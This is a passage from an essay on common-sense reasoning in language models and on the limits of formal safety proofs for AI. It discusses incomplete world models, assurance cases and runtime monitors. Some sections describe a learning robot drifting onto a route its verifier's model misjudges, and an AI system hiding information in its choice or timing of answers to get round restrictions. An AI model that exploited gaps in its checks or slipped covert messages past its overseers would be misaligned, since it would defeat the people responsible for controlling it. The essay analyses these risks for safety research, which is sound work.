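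Li and colleagues also tested how seven openly available models weigh the requirement. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for both a car wash and a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near. The models' preference for walking faded with distance along much the same curve in both cases, and the need for the car only shifted the curve towards driving. Six of the seven recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away, and changed to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. They treated the need for the car as one consideration among others, when it should have made them prefer driving at every distance.

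Irrelevant details make language models more likely to fail. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that superficial changes to a question often caused errors, and the problem persisted in 2026. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and surrounded each one with numbers that suggest a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to make the calculation 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. The models did worse when a request contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues kept the requests that a strong model had already failed, so these failure rates don't represent everyday use.

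The models usually had the knowledge they needed. When Wu and colleagues removed the misleading task and asked directly about the obstacle, models that had noticed it but carried on could often explain it correctly. Similarly, the robot had the facts about the gas pipe and the length of its drill bit but drilled anyway.

Better instructions can help a model apply information it already has, but not reliably. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reports that making one model reason in set steps raised its success on the car wash question from 0% to 85%. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same method reached 100% in a ten-line prompt but only 0–30% in a 60-line prompt of the kind companies use in their products. Li and colleagues found that some apparent improvements came from extra caution. One instruction raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points on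 questions with a hidden requirement but did not make it better at telling the paired questions apart.

Scores like these go out of date quickly. Wu and colleagues found that models with better general reasoning resisted distraction better, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored ten percentage points higher than the version before it. Later models have probably improved further. The car wash question is now so well known that a correct answer to it means little, which is another reason to prefer paired questions that are new to the model.

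### Dreyfus and Fodor after language models

Language models are a strong counterexample to Dreyfus's regress of contexts. Nobody gave Llama a list of contexts with the relevant features for each, yet it brings up strength, effort and injury when given a few words about a tug-of-war and a sore shoulder. Its skill comes from a vast number of cases, which is close to how Dreyfus thought people cope. He tied that skill to having a body, but language models have much of it without one.

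Language models get help from whoever writes the question. A person who asks for advice has already decided what is worth mentioning, and when people mention a distance, it usually matters. This may be why "50 metres" influences the answer so strongly. A robot in a kitchen gets no such hints, so success with written questions is weaker evidence that a program would cope there.

Language models also avoid the endless search that Fodor thought would defeat computers, because they don't go through their knowledge item by item. Producing the next word takes about the same amount of computation whether the subject is botany or plumbing. The models make mistakes, as people do, but the best of them did as well as people on Li and colleagues' pairs. Fodor's pessimism about what computers can do now looks wrong.

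His question about people is still open. In Wong and colleagues' software the language model stands in for human memory. Its success shows that a system can learn to retrieve relevant considerations from text, but not that people do it in a similar way. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* points out that people become competent with far less data than language models do. No one can yet fully explain how a language model comes up with one consideration and misses another, so psychologists have no full explanation to borrow.

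The robot with the teacup had to update its beliefs, do so with a reasonable amount of computation, and know whether it had considered everything it needed to. Language models have helped most with limiting the computation. They also update well in ordinary cases, though the software needed an example before it could represent an injury that affects only later matches. They have helped least with knowing whether everything necessary has been considered. Asking a model whether it has forgotten anything is often worthwhile, but the model answers using the same learned retrieval that may have missed something.

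## What a safety proof over a fixed world model leaves unproved

A designer who can't rely on a program to notice everything relevant might ask for a mathematical proof that it will behave safely. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of ways to produce one. They argue that testing is not enough, because testers can search hard for failures and still miss serious ones. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got round its safety precautions within a day.

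### A model, a specification and a verifier

The framework combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is an algorithm that checks whether the system meets the specification in the model and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

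Let π be the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses each action from what it has observed and done so far, and let m be the world model. For each state and action, m gives the possible next states and observations with their probabilities, or a range of probabilities where the modellers are unsure. The specification gives each pair of policy and model a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the system never injures anyone. The verifier calculates or bounds this score. At best it proves that a violation is impossible in the model, while a weaker result might be that the probability is at most one in a million.

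### A corridor with fire doors

Suppose a hospital buys a robot to deliver linen and wants a proof that it will never block a certain corridor. The specification requires that, whatever the robot does, there is always a clear path at least 1.2 metres wide from one end of the corridor to the other. In the world model the corridor is 2.2 metres wide and the robot is 0.6 metres wide. The robot stays close to the left-hand wall, with a gap that it measures as at most 0.2 metres, and its measurements are never wrong by more than 0.1 metres. The proof is short:

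- the true gap is at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 metres;
- the gap and the robot together take up at most 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 metres;
- at least 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3 metres of the corridor therefore stays clear.

Two fire doors stand halfway along the corridor. Magnets hold them open against the walls, and the model represents them as part of the walls. But a sensor beside them releases the magnets when it detects the kind of infrared light the robot's scanner emits. Nobody has noticed this, because people and trolleys don't set it off. On the robot's first trip, the doors swing shut behind it, and a porter pushing a bed has to stop.

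The proof contains no mistake. It is a valid deduction about a corridor in which only the robot can get in the way. To reach a conclusion about the hospital, the engineers need a longer argument:

1. In the model, the robot always leaves a clear path.
2. The model is accurate about the things it includes.
3. Nothing outside the model would change the result.
4. So the real robot always leaves a clear path in the real corridor.

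The verifier proves only that the robot leaves a clear path in the model. The engineers can check the model's accuracy with a tape measure and some trials of the scanner. The claim that the model is complete, meaning that nothing left out of it would change the result, is false in this hospital.

No verifier of this kind could have discovered that. If a second hospital were identical except that it had no such sensor, engineers who didn't know about the sensor would write the same model for both. The verifier would receive the same π and m for each hospital, so it would have to give the same answer, although the robot would be safe in only one of them. A more powerful verifier would do no better, because its input would also be the same.

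If the engineers added the sensor and the doors to the model, the verifier would find the problem. But they would have to know about the sensor first, and the larger model might still leave out something relevant about the lifts or the sprinklers.

Dalrymple and colleagues say in their definition that the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification. They add that it need not be a complete model of the world, since the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people use the system. The robot's model can presumably leave out the colour of the walls, but that judgment about relevance could be wrong, because laser scanners often measure distances to very dark surfaces less accurately.

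### What the argument needs from Fodor

The argument about the corridor needs only a small part of what Fodor believed. The engineers had to judge that the robot's scanner was irrelevant to the doors, and they based this judgment on a wrong theory about what releases the magnets. One unexpected connection was enough, so the argument doesn't require everything in the universe to be connected.

Anyone who writes a world model is doing empirical science. The engineers propose a theory of a building and use it to predict what will happen there. So it doesn't matter here whether ordinary thinking resembles science, which was the subject of much of the dispute about Fodor. It also doesn't matter whether the modeller's own thinking is a computation, because a language model that wrote the world model would need evidence for the completeness claim just as the engineers do.

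Intractability is not a problem here either. Fodor worried that a reasoner who had to consider everything would never finish, but the engineers can take years over their model, and the verifier can have as much computing power as anyone likes. Proofs are also becoming easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, into the mainstream. If he is right, proving that a robot is safe in a model will be much easier, but engineers will still have to find out what the model omits.

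The argument does need the conclusion that nobody can establish a priori that a world model is complete. So however rigorous the proof is, the engineers need evidence that their model is complete.

### The qualification problem

McCarthy met this difficulty when he tried to give programs common sense. The technical frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged, but he also needed to state what has to be true for an action to succeed. *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. McCarthy could go on adding conditions until the rule was almost impossible to apply, and somebody would still think of another. He called this the qualification problem.

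His solution was a rule of reasoning called circumscription. A programmer writes that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The program then assumes that the only obstacles are those implied by the facts it has been given. If those facts don't imply that an oar is missing, or that anything else is wrong, the program concludes that the boat can cross.

McCarthy said that this conclusion is correct only if the program's facts include all the relevant ones, and he called such conclusions conjectures. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, solvers assume by convention that there is no bridge unless the puzzle mentions one. But if six real people asked for help crossing a river, the absence of a bridge would be a hypothesis, and a sensible person would look upstream for one. The corridor proof applies the puzzle's convention to a real hospital. The robot is the only possible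 obstacle its model mentions, so the proof assumes there are no others.

### Hempel's provisos

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel found the same gap in physics, where hasty programming can't explain it. *Provisoes* (Hempel 1988) describes breaking a bar magnet in two and hanging the halves close together on long threads. The theory of magnetism seems to imply that they will swing into a straight line. But a strong external magnetic field could turn them parallel instead, and a draught could also spoil the result. The theory doesn't guarantee that such influences are absent, so the prediction needs the further assumption that they are, which Hempel called a proviso.

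He suggested thinking of provisos as "assumptions of completeness". Suppose an astronomer calculates how two stars will move around each other. Let T be Newton's theory, S₁ the state of the stars now and S₂ their state next year. T and S₁ do not imply S₂ by themselves. The inference has the form

(P and S₁ and T) → S₂,

where P is the proviso that nothing else affects the motion of the stars. It has to exclude friction, magnetism and the pressure of light, and even, as Hempel put it, "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences".

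Whether a proviso is true depends on what is actually there, however careful anyone has been. Even if the hospital's engineers had used all the information available to them, including every plan and maintenance record in the building, the proviso would still be false because of the sensor. A proviso also belongs to one application of a theory rather than to the theory as a whole, so the same robot needs a new proviso in every building, even if its software and the laws of physics are the same.

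Hempel argued that even a comprehensive system of theories usually implies no observation without a proviso, because the theories describe how various influences work but don't rule out the presence of others. He thought this was a stronger point than Duhem's about testing hypotheses together.

Hempel argued that switching to probabilities doesn't remove the need for provisos. The theory of magnetism doesn't imply even that the magnets will probably line up, because it doesn't include any figure for how often draughts or stray fields interfere. Similarly, the engineers could add a 1% chance of a stuck door to their model, perhaps from maintenance records, but that figure would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had recorded.

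It is also hard to replace a proviso with a list of exceptions. Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, considers the law that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature. The law can fail if someone is hammering on the bar, or if a rigid case confines it. But hammering isn't always an exception, since soft blows may only push the bar along if it is on a slippery surface. Anyone who tries to complete the law ends up restoring the proviso with something like "in the absence of other relevant factors".

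### Moonrise over Greenland

Computer scientists argued about this in the 1980s, when the American military was paying for research on proving programs correct. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station's radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York.

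Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, thought a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm. Such a proof shows that a program satisfies a specification, but both are based on the same model of the world. If that model leaves out the moon, the program can still satisfy the specification perfectly. He wanted his colleagues to call this "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

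He also showed how easily a specification can fail to capture what its author wants. Suppose a program must take a number C and return two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves that the program does this, gives it 14, and expects 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14, which the specification allows. Requiring that neither number be 1 still allows −1 and −14. Similarly, a buyer who specifies a refrigerator's temperature, volume, power use and price will probably not think to add that it shouldn't fling projectiles across the kitchen.

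Simulations don't close the gap, as Smith pointed out, because people build them from models too. A single trip down the real corridor would have shut the doors, but engineers could send the hospital robot down a simulated corridor a million times without shutting them, because the simulated doors are part of the wall.

The software-safety specialist Nancy Leveson has since made much the same point. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". On that view, most of the danger comes from the requirements people set for the software, which a proof takes as given.

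### Whether programs can be proved at all

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which he regarded as causal models of those structures. People can prove things about an algorithm as they can about a triangle, but Fetzer denied that they can do this for a program, which has effects only by running on a physical machine. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

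Many computer scientists were furious. Barwise reports in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that some letters to the journal accused Fetzer of knowing nothing about the subject, while another complained that he hadn't gone nearly far enough.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a quick refutation of the claim that program verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is true whatever happens, such as "the robot either moves or doesn't", every program satisfies it and the proof takes one line. This shows that people can prove something about a real program. But the proof is easy because the specification rules nothing out, so it gives the hospital no reason to trust the robot.

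Lawrence Paulson, who works on verification, makes a better reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He accepts that theorems are about mathematical models and that models leave things out. Programmers usually assume that the chip works, that nothing overheats and that nobody can break the encryption. He thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who believes that proofs make testing unnecessary, and the people who verify software don't believe that. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof covering all its functions, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's timing and whether its functions do what users expect.

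Paulson also has evidence that proofs are worth the effort. Researchers who searched for errors in CompCert, a largely verified compiler, found them in the unverified parts. This supports verification, but it also supports Smith, because it suggests that the errors remaining after a proof are in what the proof didn't cover.

Fetzer seems to have been right that a proof can't guarantee what a physical machine will do, but wrong to call verification impossible. In an online exchange, Fetzer and Martin (1990) largely agreed that the issue was whether a proof guarantees a system's performance or is only inconclusive evidence of it. Fetzer added that the question is ultimately how confident people need to be, and that they can't know how a system will perform without testing it.

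### Moving the problem

Present-day critics apply these points to AI. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis and likes formal verification. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he told supporters of the framework that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they list the dangers that worry them and ask why each would or wouldn't happen.

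He stressed that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. His example was a proposal that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for people. Biologists can't say what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so nobody could write the model such a proof would need. (One of the proposal's authors has since explained that they meant a much narrower check, against a list of approved sequences.)

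Other critics start from what engineers have proved so far. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof didn't cover the descent or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and faulty software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so eliminating every software fault would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%. These critics expect that proofs about AI systems in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of what the systems do, over short periods. They also ask how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one in the proof and has no manufacturing defect or hidden backdoor.

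Some of these objections are about difficulty and others are about completeness. In 2022, biologists could simulate little more than one very simple cell for 20 minutes, so they were far from simulating a whole human body. Faster computers and better biology could change that. The hospital's engineers could have included the sensor by adding a line or two to their model, but they left it out because they didn't know that it mattered.

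Hatfield-Dodds is right that the framework moves the problem, but this can be useful because other people can check a written model. An electrician who read that the doors were part of the wall might have objected. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety depends on some assumptions about the world.

### One in a million and one in a thousand

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the completeness claim. Call a model adequate if it is accurate about what it includes and omits nothing that would change the result. Suppose the verifier proves that, if the model is adequate, the probability of harm is at most 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. Suppose also that the probability that the model is inadequate is 10⁻³, or one in a thousand. The proof gives no information about what happens in that case, so the only safe assumption is that harm is certain. Then

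P(harm) ≤ 0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001001.

The overall bound is about one in a thousand, and the proof's figure of one in a million hardly affects it. A proof a thousand times stronger would lower the bound from 0.001001 to 0.001000, whereas halving the chance that the model was inadequate would lower it to about 0.0005.

This is a worst case, since most omissions are harmless. If only one inadequate model in a hundred led to harm, the total risk would be about 11 in a million, with ten of the 11 due to inadequate models. But the "one in a hundred" would not come from the proof either, since it is an estimate about omissions that nobody has identified.

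The figure of one in a thousand is also hard to justify. Suppose a company wants to show, from its record of modelling similar buildings, that fewer than one in a thousand of its models is inadequate. If the true rate were exactly one in a thousand, the company would still have about a 5% chance of writing 3,000 models in a row without an inadequate one, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So it would need a perfect record over roughly 3,000 buildings to have fairly strong evidence, and over about three million to support a rate below one in a million. Wiring diagrams and well-tested physics can help, but they cover only what somebody has drawn or studied.

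McCarthy had a more basic worry about such figures. He noticed that people settle on the normal interpretation of a situation before they consider sea monsters and hidden bridges, so they usually don't list the possibilities to which they would have to assign probabilities. An engineer can still write down 10⁻³ for "everything I haven't thought of", which is better than assuming zero. But adding this rough judgment to the proof's calculated 10⁻⁶ makes the total look more precise than it is.

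Dalrymple and colleagues do a related calculation for a system that acts in n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a second and ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability is about 92% for a day and 55% for a week. The formula is correct, but the proof doesn't supply ε, so the engineers have to get it some other way. The formula also suits occasional errors better than omissions from the model, such as the sensor that shuts the doors every time the robot passes.

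### Why a good average is not enough

People get by with incomplete models all the time. The research on heuristics showed that someone who considers two or three cues can do as well as someone who considers eight. Why can't an engineer's model be incomplete and good enough in the same way?

One reason is that heuristics and proofs are held to different standards. A heuristic can be wrong often and still succeed if its rivals do worse on average. A proof that a robot never blocks a corridor is supposed to cover every case, so a single blocked corridor refutes the claim about the real robot.

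Heuristics also work well where mistakes do little harm. A player running for a ball can correct a false step, a cook who serves veal to the wrong guest can apologise, and on most days a porter who finds the fire doors shut will just push them open. Smith observed that people often learn how good their models are only by acting on them, provided they have "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes". A country that had launched nuclear weapons because it mistook the rising moon for an attack could not have learned from the mistake.

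The other difference is that a capable AI system searches for good ways to reach its goal, and this search can lead it to the cases that the model gets wrong. Suppose the hospital robot has 1,000 possible routes and only one of them passes the sensor. If it chose routes at random, it would shut the doors on about one trip in a thousand. If it instead learns from its delivery times, it will find that the route past the sensor is the fastest, because the shut doors keep people out of its way, and it will start taking that route on nearly every trip. It does this without representing doors or aiming to block anyone. The verifier approves the route each time because the corridor stays clear in the model.

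Dalrymple and colleagues describe this danger for safety specifications. A measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgments in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). The same can happen when the world model omits a variable, as the robot's route shows. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue against relying on tests, because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. That argument also applies to the people who write the model, since an adversary may find out about the sensor before they do.

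Paulson uses cars to show why experience with ordinary machines is a poor guide here. After a short test drive, an experienced driver can predict fairly well how a car will handle on a steep hill or in bad weather. A computer system is more like a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Most drivers would never encounter that condition, but someone who wanted the car to explode could put 26 leaves under it.

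## Guarantees that do not assume a complete model

Supporters of safety proofs know that their models leave things out, and they have several replies to critics. A reply may remove the claim that the model is complete, replace it with a weaker claim that is easier to support, or only move it to another part of the argument.

### Bridges and aeroplanes

The critics' argument may seem to discredit guarantees that millions of people already rely on. Engineers certify bridges and aeroplanes with calculations about fixed models, though nobody has a complete model of either. If incomplete models made guarantees worthless, those certificates would be worthless too.

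But the argument implies only that engineers also need evidence about what their model leaves out, and bridge builders have plenty of it. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. They credit better theory, but it improved partly because collapses showed engineers what they had omitted. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State broke up in a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour. Its designers had allowed for much stronger steady winds, but not for the way wind can make a light, narrow deck twist.

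Bridges also have safety margins and passive surroundings. A beam that can carry three times the expected load will survive many unforeseen loads, whatever their cause, and the wind is not directed at a bridge's weakest point.

Aeroplanes have to meet a much stricter standard. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in critical software, put the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure at about one in a billion flying hours. Testing alone cannot show that an aeroplane meets this standard. If testers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n is about 50%, so they would need about a billion hours of tests, or 115,000 years.

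Engineers manage with far less because they start with good reasons to think that the system has no critical fault. Suppose they are 95% sure of this. Let x be the chance that a system with a fault would get through n hours. If its failure rate is constant, its chance of getting through 11n hours is x¹¹. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another 10n is then

(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x),

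which is at least 96% whatever x is. A short period of testing can therefore justify a longer period in service, and a good record in service can justify a longer one still. But the calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, and the 95% has to come from knowledge of the system and its surroundings.

That knowledge is sometimes wrong. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures that did occur to the requirements themselves. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. This record supports Leveson's point about unsafe requirements.

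Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps and find only three in the framework that Dalrymple and colleagues propose: describing the environment, stating the safety requirements, and verifying the system. One missing step is hazard analysis, the search for circumstances that could lead to harm. The framework may include it implicitly, but Bloomfield and Rushby want it made explicit because it is difficult and often goes wrong.

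AI systems have only some of the advantages of bridges and aeroplanes. Developers of large neural networks don't understand in detail how the networks work, and replace them too quickly to build up long track records. The surroundings of an AI system also react to it. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a million safe miles by a self-driving car would become a poor guide to its safety if other drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them. A slow robot on a fixed route is much more like a bridge than an agent with internet access is.

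Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require sufficiently accurate world models to be possible. This is a good reason to think such models can exist, but not that engineers will have one. A plan also requires less knowledge than a guarantee, because it needs only one route to harm and the guarantee has to rule out all of them.

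### Leaving behaviour open

Engineers can also write a model that leaves some behaviour open. An ordinary probabilistic model might assign a 90% chance that a person who meets the hospital robot steps aside. A nondeterministic model gives a range of possible actions without probabilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterministic models for human behaviour, which is too complex to predict accurately with a model that people can also understand.

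Suppose a robot travels at 1 metre per second and needs one second and half a metre to stop. Its model assumes that people can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction and can change direction at any time. In the worst case, someone walks straight at the robot and covers 2 metres while it brakes. If the robot starts braking whenever a person comes within 2.5 metres, it will have stopped by the time anyone reaches it. This works for people who are distracted, drunk or playing a game, although the engineers never listed those possibilities. It fails for a child on a scooter at 4 metres per second, because that exceeds the assumed speed limit.

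A safety margin has a similar effect. The proof about the corridor showed that at least 1.3 metres would stay clear, and the specification required 1.2. The corridor therefore still meets the specification if other things, such as a handrail that nobody measured, take up as much as 0.1 metres. The engineers need only claim that everything else together takes up at most 0.1 metres, rather than that nothing else matters. This claim is weaker than completeness because it limits the size of an effect without requiring a list of causes.

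The fire doors are a counterexample to the weaker claim too. To cover them, the model would have to allow other things to fill the whole corridor, and then nobody could prove that it stays clear. The engineers would at least learn from the failed proof how much they were assuming.

Defenders of the framework answer that a model has to be accurate, but not exact. It can be true that a machine stays below 50 degrees, for example, without the model giving its exact temperature. This is a good reply to the complaint that the world is too complicated to predict in detail. But a modeller can allow for a range of temperatures only after thinking of temperature, and the hospital's engineers didn't allow for the doors moving because they thought the doors couldn't move.

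At the far end of the scale, Dalrymple and colleagues consider specifications that hold in every possible world and so need no world model. For example, engineers could prove that the robot's program never orders a speed above 1 metre per second. The proof doesn't assume a complete model of the surroundings, but it covers only the program's orders, and the robot might still roll faster on a steep ramp.

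### Theories that nobody has thought of

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio proposed an AI system that considers many theories of the world at once. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, neural networks would sample theories according to how probable the data makes them. Calculating these probabilities exactly would take far too long, but the approximation should improve with more computing power.

Suppose that three theories remain when the system considers an action. One has a probability of 90% and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm. Another has a probability of 8% and predicts a 5% chance, and the last has a probability of 2% and predicts a 60% chance. The average risk, weighted by probability, is about 1.7%. A cautious system could instead use the highest risk predicted by any theory with a probability of at least 1%. That risk is 60% in this example, so the system would refuse to act.

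In 2024 Bengio and colleagues derived bounds on harm for systems of this kind. Such caution can work because of a general fact about Bayesian updating. If the true theory starts with probability p, then with probability at least 1 − δ its probability never falls below δp, however much data arrives. For example, if p is 10% and δ is 1%, there is at least a 99% chance that the true theory's probability never falls below 0.1%. In that case, a system that considers every theory with a probability of at least 0.1% will always consider the true one.

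But if the true theory isn't among those the system can consider, p is zero and the bound is useless. The proposal therefore still assumes completeness, but only of at least one theory among many rather than of a single model. This is easier to believe, unless all the theories have the same gap. For example, a thousand theories of the hospital will all predict that the fire doors stay open if they all treat the doors as part of the wall.

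In 2025 Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It could assess actions that other AI systems propose. Its caution, too, would depend on which theories it could consider.

Nobody can calculate how likely harm is if the true theory is one that nobody has thought of. This is a problem for the natural remedy of reserving some probability for such theories, as the engineer did when she allowed for an unknown constant factor. If the cautious system treated a 1% reserve as one more theory and assumed the worst about it, it would expect harm from every action and never act. Someone would have to justify any milder assumption.

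The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø asked in 2013 how beliefs should change when a person thinks of a new possibility. Ordinary Bayesian updating only redistributes probability among possibilities already under consideration. Under their rule, called reverse Bayesianism, adding a new possibility lowers the probabilities of the old ones but keeps their ratios the same. The doctor who added a drug to the possible causes of a rash followed this rule, since measles remained nine times as likely as scarlet fever.

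The rule doesn't suit every discovery. If the doctor had never considered vaccination and now learns that many children have had the measles vaccine, measles should become less likely compared with scarlet fever. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have raised objections of this kind. The rule also doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who expect to make discoveries. The extended theory includes the reserve, but people still have to decide how large it should be.

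### Checks while the system runs

Engineers can also look for signs, while a system is running, that its model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a monitor compare the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to a trusted backup if the two differ. Switching off a self-driving car at full speed would be dangerous, so its backup has to bring it safely to a stop. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026), Zou similarly argues that a vehicle must keep checking whether it is still in the conditions engineers validated it for, since visibility, for instance, can get worse.

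One design lets a powerful controller act only while a simpler one could still bring the system to safety. The verifier only has to check a couple of steps ahead, because the simpler controller can take over whenever the next steps would make recovery impossible. This makes the proof much easier, but the proof still relies on a model to determine which situations are recoverable.

Monitoring is most useful when a few measurements reveal trouble whatever its cause. Bloomfield and Rushby give two examples. Operators of a nuclear reactor watch a few flows, temperatures and pressures, and an animal's temperature, breathing and heart rate indicate its health. A vet can tell that a feverish dog is ill before knowing why. The completeness claim is then that every dangerous surprise will show up in the measurements early enough for the backup to deal with it.

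In the hospital, a camera on the back of the robot would have recorded the doors closing. If the robot had then stopped next to the sensor with its scanner running, it would have released the doors again each time somebody opened them. The engineers would have chosen stopping as the safe response using the same incomplete model.

Even an imperfect monitor can reduce risk a great deal. In the earlier calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an inadequate model limited the guarantee to about one in a thousand. If a monitor prevented harm in 90% of those cases, the bound would become

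0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.000101,

or about one in ten thousand. The difficulty is finding evidence for the 90%. Engineers can test the monitor only on surprises that they have invented or that have already happened.

### Narrower tasks and fewer outputs

Another approach is to restrict the system until very little can matter. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI agent that interacts only with a theorem prover, adding formal facts to a library. The rules of logic determine whether a proof is valid, so establishing its validity requires no evidence about the outside world, except evidence that the checker works. People need evidence about the world again when they use the result. A fast method of factoring large numbers could be correct and still break much of the encryption that banks rely on.

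Supporters also want to limit what a system can communicate through its choice of answer. If 1,024 answers to a question are equally acceptable, an AI system could hide 10 bits of information in its choice, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If it has to prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can choose only whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit. But if it can also choose among 1,024 moments to reply, it can hide 10 bits in the timing, unless whoever designed the restriction anticipated that.

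Biology is a harder case. Some supporters suggest comparing each protein in a proposed virus with every protein on the surface of a human cell, to check whether it could help the virus enter. They would reject anything doubtful, even if that meant losing some useful gene therapies. This avoids simulating a whole body, but it requires a complete account of how viruses get into cells. Influenza viruses, for example, attach to a sugar called sialic acid, so a model that included the surface proteins without their sugars could miss these viruses.

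Supporters accept that their methods suit power grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because scientists understand grids and supply chains well. Narrowing a task therefore weakens the completeness claim most where people already know a lot about what matters.

### A demand that no doubt remain

Safety engineers have long had to combine proofs with other evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby propose that this argument should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts can remain if people have examined them and decided that they don't matter, but the argument is not indefeasible if there "may be doubts that we do not know about".

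They also want each step to be deductive. An argument about the hospital robot might run:

1. The robot deals safely with each hazard on the list.
2. The list includes every hazard, alone and in combination.
3. So the robot is safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the statement that the list includes every hazard a side-claim. It makes the claim of completeness explicit, so critics can challenge it. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, they suggest supporting it with evidence that a team diligently applied an accepted method of hazard analysis. Such evidence is useful, but a diligent team could still have missed the sensor beside the fire doors.

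In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that indefeasible confidence is not certainty, and that conditions such as completeness are often the main source of remaining doubt. Elsewhere they say the standard is met when they "cannot conceive of any new information that would change our judgments". By that description, the hospital's engineers could honestly have met the standard on the morning of the robot's first trip. The standard is useful because it makes people look for doubts, but whether they have met it depends partly on what they can imagine.

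The remaining doubt is also difficult to quantify. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to part of an argument that an AI system could not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part has seven components, so 95% confidence overall requires 99.3% confidence in each one (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

Multiplying in this way can reward omissions. If the assessors gave 89% to an eighth component stating that the analysis was complete, the total would fall to about 85%. Deleting that component would bring the total back to 95% without making the system any safer. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the formula for general use, partly because it takes little account of how the parts of an argument support each other. They also check an argument's logic before calculating any probabilities, and that check should reveal a missing side-claim.

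### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a consideration that would undermine an argument or its conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish evidence against a claim from flaws in the evidence for it. A report that the doors had shut during a test would be evidence against the claim that the corridor stays clear. Learning that the scanner was off during the test would show only that the test was poor evidence.

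They recommend asking how much more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. One measure of this is

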